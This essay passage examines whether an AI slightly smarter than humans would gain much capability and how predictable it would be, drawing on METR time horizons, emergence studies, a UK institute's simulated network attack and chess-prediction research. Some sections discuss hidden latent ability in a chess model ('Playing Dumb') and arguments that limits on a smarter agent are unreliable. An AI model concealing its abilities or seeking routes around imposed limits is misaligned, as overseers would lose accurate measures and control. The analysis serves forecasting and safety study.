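These results count against the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of 120, but they don't support a sudden jump in its benefits either. A straight line on a graph of IQ also doesn't show that the benefits are proportional to intelligence, because test makers assign IQ scores by rank so that they form a bell curve. Samples of ordinary people also contain few exceptional ones, and in a sample of 48,558, only about 65 would have an IQ above 145.

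Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for students about to leave school. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 participants from the top 1 percent for more than 25 years. Even within this group, those with higher scores at 13 later had more patents, publications and academic posts. Whether participants were relatively better at mathematics or at language helped predict the field of their achievements. In a later study of 1,586 participants, higher mathematics scores predicted more patents and scientific publications even among people with the same level of degree.

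Matthew Makel and colleagues (2016) studied an even higher-scoring group, 259 people from a similar programme who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By the age of 40, 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent held patents, many times the rates in the general population. Family background, ambition and the special teaching that many of these children received could explain some of their success, so the figures probably overstate the effect of ability alone.

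A study of pay seems to contradict this. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

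However, the two findings can both be right, because the Swedish study measured how clever high earners are, while Brown and his colleagues measured how well clever people do. If each additional point of ability raises every man's wage by the same amount, and luck occasionally brings an enormous windfall, the very highest earners will mostly be lucky men of fairly high ability, because there are many more of those than geniuses. The military also sorted scores into nine bands, the highest covering roughly the top 4 percent, so the test could hardly distinguish a very able man from an extraordinary one. Bernt Bratsberg and colleagues later found no such plateau among conscripts in Finland and Norway. The Swedish result does show that very high pay is weak evidence of very high intelligence.

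Brain size lets us compare differences among people with differences between species. In a 2022 review covering more than 26,000 people, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Simon Cox and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.28 with general intelligence in brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. Since brain volume varies by roughly 9 percent from person to person, a brain 10 percent larger than average goes with about four extra IQ points. That is a small difference, and some of it may come from causes that affect both brain size and IQ, such as childhood nutrition. Some people with microcephaly, a condition that stunts brain growth, have brains about the size of a chimpanzee's and still learn to speak, which no chimpanzee has done. Within our species, size matters much less than how the brain is built and how well it works.

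### Beyond the human range

A short enough piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight, so the straight lines that Brown and his colleagues found could be part of a curve that bends upwards, flattens out or meets a threshold just above the highest human scores. Even the precocious children in Stanley's study had human brains, and the tests used to select them contained only questions that a human could answer.

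People may also differ in intelligence for reasons that will not apply to improved machines. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people carry more than others. AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random piece of a machine, which usually makes the machine worse. It does not follow that adding a random piece would make it better. If geniuses are mostly people with few harmful mutations, differences among humans show how much harm these mutations do, but very little about how hard it is to improve on an undamaged brain or how much the improvement would achieve.

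*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that a small change in a brain's settings can bring a large gain in capability near the level of genius. It bases this on estimates that a great physics professor is about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean and Einstein about 6.4. On a bell curve, however, about 270 of the world's eight billion people would be above the first level and probably no more than one above the second, and nobody has measured physicists' ability that precisely. Historians also chose Einstein for his discoveries, which depended on his interests and on which problems were ready to be solved in 1905, as well as on his intelligence.

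Many rewards among humans, including wages, prizes and chess titles, depend on rank. If a slightly more able applicant gets the only physics professorship, the difference in ability may greatly affect both applicants' careers but barely affect progress in physics. Studies of individual success can therefore exaggerate what extra intelligence adds to the world. They can also understate it, because a discovery may benefit millions of people who never pay the discoverer.

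The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks comparing Einstein with other people is a better guide to superhuman AI than comparing humans with mice. *Superintelligence 8* quotes his objection that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Einstein's physics changed the world, but he had little power himself. In 1939 he signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, but he could only ask the government to act. Building the bomb took more than 100,000 people, and the US Army refused him clearance to work on it. Like every other genius, he had one body and one working life, and he could not be copied.

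## What AI systems show about small gains

AI developers release models of different ability only months apart, and testers can give each model the same tasks as often as they like. This is close to giving the same problem to Einstein and a slightly less intelligent copy of him, which nobody could do. A newer model usually knows more than an older one, so its scores reflect both knowledge and intelligence. But these comparisons avoid many of the differences that make species hard to compare.

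### Index points and hours of work

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it is arbitrary. The group set Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so ten points are half the distance between them.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a person, METR puts the model's chance of success at

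1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to each project, and someone who already knew it would need less time.

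| Model | Release | Index score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | about 12 hours |

The index scores come from Epoch AI. The horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January figures (METR, 2026), and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's March analysis (METR, 2026). From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24.2 points and the horizon became 61 times as long, or 5.5 times as long for every ten points. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by only 5.6 points and the horizon became 3.4 times as long, which would be about nine times as long for every ten points.

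It would be easy to conclude that each point now brings more than it used to. But small changes to the figures can strengthen that pattern or reverse it:

| Change to the figures | Horizon multiplier per ten points, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Horizon multiplier per ten points, GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 9 |
| METR's earlier set of tasks | 3.8 | no figure |
| GPT-5's horizon 20% shorter | 5.0 | 13 |
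| Claude Opus 4.6 on unpublished tasks only | 5.5 | 3.5 |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and shortened GPT-4's by 35 percent. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had lengthened recent models' horizons, cutting some by up to 20 percent. The figure for GPT-5 dates from before this correction, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from after it. The last row excludes tasks that are public online, which reduces the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

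The data are thinnest for long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Better results can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the model's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. In a January post by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the original work on horizons complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

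Equal increases in human working time may not be equally hard for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is in the easier range, while all of the later rise is above it. This makes the later rise more impressive, but the result on unpublished tasks makes it less so.

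The index has no natural unit, so an elasticity calculated from it means little. The elasticity from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is 64, but it would be 106 if Epoch added 100 to every score. Epoch also fits its index with a curve much like METR's, in which adding points multiplies a model's odds of success, so it is unsurprising that adding points also multiplies the horizon.

The comparison does show that models with a fairly small gap on general tests can differ greatly in the length of task they can handle. METR has since added much longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

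### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A horizon averages over many tasks, so it can grow smoothly even if a model gains individual skills all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases where skills seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On one set of arithmetic problems, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only in a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Extending the flat trend from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

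Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the score is *p*⁵, which rises from 3 to 59 percent as *p* rises from 50 to 90 percent. With credit for each correct digit, the score would be *p*, and the improvement would look steady.

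"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. With partial credit, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores rose smoothly as the models got larger. The paper also shows that a harsh enough scoring method can make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks.

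This is strong evidence that the underlying skill often grows gradually, but the harsh mark, which counts only fully correct answers, may be the one that matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. If a job needs all five digits, a model that gets 90 percent of digits right is useful far more often than one that gets 50 percent right, even if the improvement was gradual. Skills can therefore improve gradually, as Christiano expects, and still have sudden effects, as Yudkowsky warns.

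In later experiments, some jumps remained even when models could earn partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes and compared them by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used continuous scores. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in the same year that this level is not fixed. When they gave models extra training on a task, the jump appeared in weaker models.

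Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times, changing only the random starting point. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between. The chance of learning the skill rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

METR's March analysis contains a recent example of the same ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks apart and differ by about six index points. On four published tasks in AI research, the older model succeeded between 0 and 50 percent of the time and the newer one between 86 and 100 percent. On one of them the rate went from 0 to 100 percent. But in these tasks a model has to improve something as much as it can, and METR scores the result as a pass or a fail. An older model that always fell just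 short of the pass mark would score 0 percent and seem unable to do the task at all.

### Long chains of simple steps

If errors are independent, a small rise in accuracy per step greatly lengthens the chain of steps a model can complete. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure only how reliably a model carries out a plan, they gave it the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model received a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn it got one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

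Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, so they would have scored about the same on a short test. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than the smaller ones, which fits the formula for chains of steps.

The errors were not independent, though. Models became less accurate as a run went on, only partly because they had more text to keep track of. The researchers showed this by editing the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made later, and larger models still had this problem.

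In an invented example, a model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per step completes a 69-step task half the time. If its accuracy starts at 99 percent but falls by a tenth of a percentage point with each step, it completes only about 28 steps half the time. Applying the formula for independent errors to its first-step accuracy would overestimate that length by more than a factor of two.

Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly avoided this decline. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best. The largest gain therefore came more from changing how models work through a problem than from making the same kind of model slightly bigger. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that better algorithms matter more than larger brains.

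GPT-5's success in METR's tests also depended heavily on the particular task. On tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally gives a model six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3 percent of tasks. GPT-5 mostly either had the abilities a task required or lacked them, so running it again would often not have helped. A longer horizon therefore mostly means that a model has reached the level of ability needed for more tasks.

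### A simulated attack on a company's network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's next, stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

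Mythos Preview was about 38 percent better by number of steps, and the number of completed attacks rose from zero. An attacker who gets halfway may still do harm, but one who needs the last step gets no benefit from the first 31. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, pointed out in May that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. If he is right, the model crossed this threshold without an unusual leap in general ability. That means an ordinary step up in general ability can make a serious new capability possible, though people could also take his point as reassurance about Mythos Preview.

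Some steps of the attack also seem to be harder than others. If all the steps were equally difficult, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each one about 95 percent of the time and finish about 22 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 finished none, which suggests that it kept getting stuck at particular steps. This is weak evidence, since a model with a 22 percent chance of finishing would still fail ten times in a row about 9 percent of the time. Mythos Preview also had only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent.

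The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and the institute did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. The simulation therefore does not show how much a slightly better attacker would gain against an active defender. The gain might be much smaller, or the better attacker might succeed where a weaker one would always be caught.

### Faster coding, fewer extra releases

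Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported in September 2026 that using AI for ordinary programming had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. This gives an elasticity of about 0.17 between writing code and releasing software. By the bottleneck formula, releases would rise by 30 percent if writing code took up a little over a third of the work and AI did not speed up the rest, such as deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing what breaks.

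The real share could be different, because 180 percent is their highest estimate and more code does not always mean more progress. A programmer with an AI assistant may write longer code for the same feature, or start projects that nobody finishes. Even so, a very large increase in the code programmers wrote had shrunk to a modest increase in the software released to the public.

AI research is a harder case, because its product is better AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's research pace. The card did estimate a speedup from AI of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 times as the estimate in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

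Newer evidence puts the speedup close to a doubling. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for models that the company had not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to its findings in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

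The estimate depends heavily on method. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Measuring a speedup in index points is also accurate only if a point represents the same improvement at 160 as at 140. If points are easier to gain higher up the scale, the real acceleration is smaller than the measured one.

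Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

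The uncertainty matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reached that threshold, and that in August it did not believe it had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

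Even a doubling of the company's pace is small compared with the gains Anthropic's staff report in their own work. Those who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. If both estimates are accurate, the bottleneck formula implies that the company's pace would double if AI made about 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast. Going from 6 to 12 times as productive would then have raised the company's pace by only 9 percent.

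METR treats the staff estimates as very weak evidence, and its earlier research supports that caution. In a 2025 trial, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when they used it. Their tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better now at judging how much AI helps them.

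### Where better models made less difference

METR has also tried to compare AI with human researchers by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of roughly $2,500.

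It then let six AI models continue from a recent record, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement once METR discounted gains due to chance. GPT-5.5, nearly nine index points above GPT-5, gained about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, 14 points above Opus 4.1, gained about 1.5 percent. By METR's estimate of human costs, people could have gained about 4 percent for $10,000. The newer models crossed a threshold by making any gain at all, but their gains were still small.

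The models did even worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a horizon of many hours on programming tasks may therefore be little help in choosing which program to write.

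Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress even in programming and research. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than METR's measurements suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

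In real work, people choose which tasks to give a model. They may give a better model messier jobs than they would have trusted to the old one, so its success rate could stay about the same even as it became far more useful. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but they leave out most of the messiness of real work. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

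Gains therefore multiplied mostly on long, well-defined tasks that a computer could check, and faded where the work depended on judgement or on other people. Extra intelligence may achieve less in that kind of work. Or the models may have gained less of it there, because developers improve them largely by rewarding success, which is easiest when a program can recognise it. A rising score on the index cannot be used to tell these explanations apart, since most of its tests also have answers that a program can mark.

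## How predictable a slightly smarter system would be

People facing a machine a little more intelligent than themselves might want to predict exactly what it will do next, how its efforts will turn out, which new abilities it will have, or what it is trying to achieve. Some of these are much easier to predict than others. A club player facing a grandmaster can't name the grandmaster's next move, but knows that the grandmaster wants to win and almost certainly will. Some writers expect people to be as helpless as chimpanzees, who cannot foresee what people will do to their forest, but that comparison may fit some of these predictions better than others.

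### Knowing who will win but not how

An author cannot work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he considered writing a story whose hero was the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

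Yudkowsky named "Vingean uncertainty" after Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves by intuition, but they knew it would try to win. As a chess program improves, its programmers become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. The article explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

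A thought experiment in the article separates this uncertainty from ordinary randomness. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue, because a move you thought unlikely is probably a good one you overlooked if Deep Blue made it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

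Games as simple as noughts and crosses are exceptions, because people already know the best play and no machine can surprise them by playing better. Predicting that Deep Blue will win also requires knowing its goal, which is easy in chess and may be hard elsewhere.

### What Yampolskiy's proof covers

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives an argument for why the moves themselves are unpredictable. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can make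 such predictions.

Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot predict a smarter system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", even if they know its final goals, and he accepts that they can still do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. If so, a system slightly smarter than people would surprise them only slightly more than another person would.

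The proof cannot confirm or refute that rule, because it applies equally to a system that outwits people once a year and to one that outwits them every minute. The contradiction arises only if someone predicts all of the system's decisions. A person who predicted 99 out of 100 could still be less intelligent than the system, and the one they missed could be trivial or important.

Arbital also limits its argument to prediction without the help of a machine. Anyone with a copy of a chess program and a similar computer can usually find the program's next move by running it. AI developers can likewise test their own systems in simulated situations before using them in real ones. Such tests help only as far as the simulation matches the real situation, and they don't explain why the system acts as it does.

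Yampolskiy also cites a more general result, Rice's theorem from the theory of computation, which implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a certain way. But the theorem covers stupid programs as well as clever ones, so it has little to do with superior intelligence. People can also still prove things about a particular program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or under control.

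### How often weaker players could guess the move

Chess websites store millions of games by players of every strength, so researchers can measure how predictable stronger players are. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, nine neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players at one rating level, and the levels ranged from 1100 to 1900. The tests left out the first few moves of each game, which many players memorise, and moves by players who were about to run out of time.

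A later paper, *Maia-2* (2024), reports that the 1100 network predicted 51.5 percent of the moves of players rated up to 1600 and 45.9 percent of the moves of players rated over 2000. By the Elo formula, the 1100-rated players it learned from would score less than one point in 100 games against players rated over 2000. A random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5 percent of the time.

The best network in the paper, which learned from players at all levels, predicted only 53.9 percent of the stronger players' moves. Learning from stronger players thus removed about one in seven of the 1100 network's misses. Many of the remaining misses have nothing to do with the players' greater skill, because the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position. The best network was slightly better at predicting strong players than weak ones, perhaps because good moves have reasons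 behind them and blunders vary more.

Later gains in predicting human moves did not depend on stronger play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reached 57.1 percent accuracy on a different set of games, partly by giving its network the preceding positions as well as the current one. In the original Maia experiments, letting a network search ahead made it worse at predicting people's moves, although search normally makes a program play better.

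These networks are not weak players themselves. Each was trained on more games than anyone could study in a lifetime, and it picks the most popular move at its level, which avoids many individual blunders. An actual 1100-rated player would probably guess less well. Accuracy on single moves is also a poor guide to accuracy on whole plans. If each guess has an independent 46 percent chance of being right, ten in a row will be right about once in 2,400 attempts. At 54 percent, it is about once in 500, so even the best network would hardly ever predict ten moves in a row.

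McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared their networks with one another and with the chess engines Stockfish, which relies on searching ahead, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself.

| Compared with the 1100 network | Same move chosen |
|---|---|
| 1300 network | 79% |
| 1500 network | 74% |
| 1900 network | 65% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 57% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 32% |
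| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 42% |
| Stockfish, searching one move deep | 43% |

The 1300 network's choice differed from the 1100 network's in about a fifth of positions. Some of that difference is noise, since two networks trained on different games at the same level would also disagree at times. Yet a player rated 200 points higher scores about 75% against the lower-rated one. A slightly better player therefore mostly makes the same moves as a slightly worse one and gains its advantage in a minority of positions.

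Those positions are unlikely to be easy to predict. All the networks predicted moves best when one move was much better than any other, as when a player can recapture a piece. Their accuracy fell when several moves looked about equally good. Someone forecasting a slightly smarter machine might build a good record on routine decisions and then do worse on the hard ones.

### Options nobody has thought of

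Chess players know every legal move, but nobody knows everything an intelligent agent could do in the world. In the last part of his 2013 paper on intelligence explosions, Yudkowsky argues that a smarter mind will look for its best opportunities where our knowledge has gaps. People in the nineteenth century did not foresee molecular nanotechnology, and people in the eleventh century would have taken much of today's technology for magic. He calls the comparison important but dangerous.

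His main point is that a capable agent can choose among options unknown to us, so our ignorance of those options should raise our estimate of what it could achieve. Suppose a sealed box is equally likely to contain a prize of $100 or a bill for $100. Someone who has to accept it unopened gains nothing on average, while someone who can look first and refuse the bill gains $50. If the amounts rise to $1,000, the first person's average gain is still zero, but the second's rises to $500. Similarly, the discoveries people have missed may include many terrible ideas, but a capable agent would reject those.

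Yudkowsky concludes that attempts to set limits on a smarter agent's power are fundamentally unreliable. He finds this argument uncomfortably hard to defeat, since it would sound just as convincing in a world with no great discoveries left, and he doesn't know how people in such a world could tell. He also doesn't think the argument makes it certain that a being "marginally smarter than human" would take over the universe in five seconds. A slightly smarter mind can make only some of the discoveries that people can't, and those may be minor.

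Vinding quotes two replies. In one, the economist Robin Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. On this view, abstract thought was a one-time gain, like language. Humans have it, and they also have sciences of mind such as computer science and neuroscience, so Hanson expects them to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

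The writer Ramez Naam considers the most extreme machine he can think of, a computer built around an entire star. He can use physics to calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. Machines like this around different stars could not exchange messages faster than light. Because each machine's resources would be finite, he expects its parts to compete for them, as game theory and evolutionary theory suggest.

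Bostrom made a similar reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought people could predict a good deal from the values of the first superintelligence's builders, if they succeeded in passing those values on to it.

### Whether such limits are tight enough

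Naam's calculation estimates the machine's resources but not what it would do with them. Many physical limits are also too loose to constrain a machine slightly smarter than us. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 20 watts is enough for roughly seven thousand billion billion erasures a second. A common rough estimate puts the brain's computing speed at a million billion operations a second. Even if each operation took a thousand erasures, the brain would be thousands of times below the limit, so this limit rules out nothing that anyone expects a slightly smarter machine to do.

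Other limits on prediction are much tighter. AI Impacts calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball among round bumpers. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper. Measuring the position ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than one and a half bounces. A slightly smarter forecaster could therefore predict almost no further ahead, and a vastly smarter one not much further.

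However, a good pinball player doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because the flippers let the player correct the ball's path repeatedly. Similarly, a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than five trillion years, on average, to guess a 128-bit encryption key, but thieves avoid the calculation by stealing the key or tricking its owner. A firm limit on one method limits the outcome only if no other method exists, and Yudkowsky expects a smarter mind to be good at finding other methods.

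History only partly supports Hanson and Naam. People in the tenth century could think abstractly but could not have foreseen the twentieth, although human brains hardly changed in between. We can reason with modern physics and economics, which they lacked, but nobody can say how much those fields are still missing. The surprises came from new knowledge, so a machine no smarter than people could produce similar ones if it did a great deal of research.

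Fox is highly confident of only two limits on what machines will ever do, which are that they won't break the laws of physics or compute what is uncomputable even in principle. Experts who claimed further limits have often been wrong, for instance when they said that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Economics can offer more useful limits, such as how much slow experiments hold back research, but these rest on assumptions that a clever agent might overturn.

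### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have done best when they extended a well-measured trend by a known amount. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, before GPT-4 had finished training, the company extended the trend from smaller models to predict how accurately GPT-4 would model text. The largest of those models had used one ten-thousandth as much computing power. The company also closely predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

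GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest of those problems, though. In another test, on hindsight, models had to judge whether someone made a good bet, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

People who forecast broader progress have mostly guessed too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute judged from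 recent test results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Trend lines have also underestimated progress. The UK AI Security Institute had fitted a trend to the length of the cyberattack tasks that models can complete on their own. In May 2026 it reported, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that the next models had exceeded that trend. Extending the trend would have correctly predicted that models would improve, but not how soon. That error could be serious for a defender who planned to finish new protections just before they were needed.

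These forecasts covered only abilities that somebody had thought to ask about. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) lists some that few people would have put on a questionnaire. One is telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes, which he says people could not efficiently learn to do without computers. Specialised programs could already do this in 2020, so an unexpected ability need not come from a mind that is superior overall. People could also check the programs' answers against medical records, even though they could not see the pattern themselves.

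Ordinary tests may also miss an ability that a system already has. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Maia that imitates players at a rating the user chooses. The researchers picked positions in which it blundered at low settings and found the best move at high ones. Its internal activity held nearly the same information on threats and other features of the position at every setting, and the researchers could read that information with 96 percent accuracy.

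They then retrained only the network's last layer, which holds about 8 percent of its parameters. At the lowest settings, its success rate at finding the best move rose from 14 to 83 percent. An observer who judged the network only by its moves before the retraining would have badly underestimated how much a small change could improve its play. The researchers picked positions that the network could already solve at another setting, which favours a large effect. Still, a modest change to a model may cause a similarly large jump in what it does without making it much more intelligent.

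### Surprise that needs no superior intelligence

In the chess comparison, the 1100 network chose the same move as Stockfish about equally often whether Stockfish searched 15 moves deep or only one. The deep version is far stronger, so strength cannot explain why both were so hard to predict. Stockfish is hard for a model of human play to predict at any level because it chooses moves differently from people. The 1100 network matched the 1900 network much more often, which models better players who still think like weaker ones.

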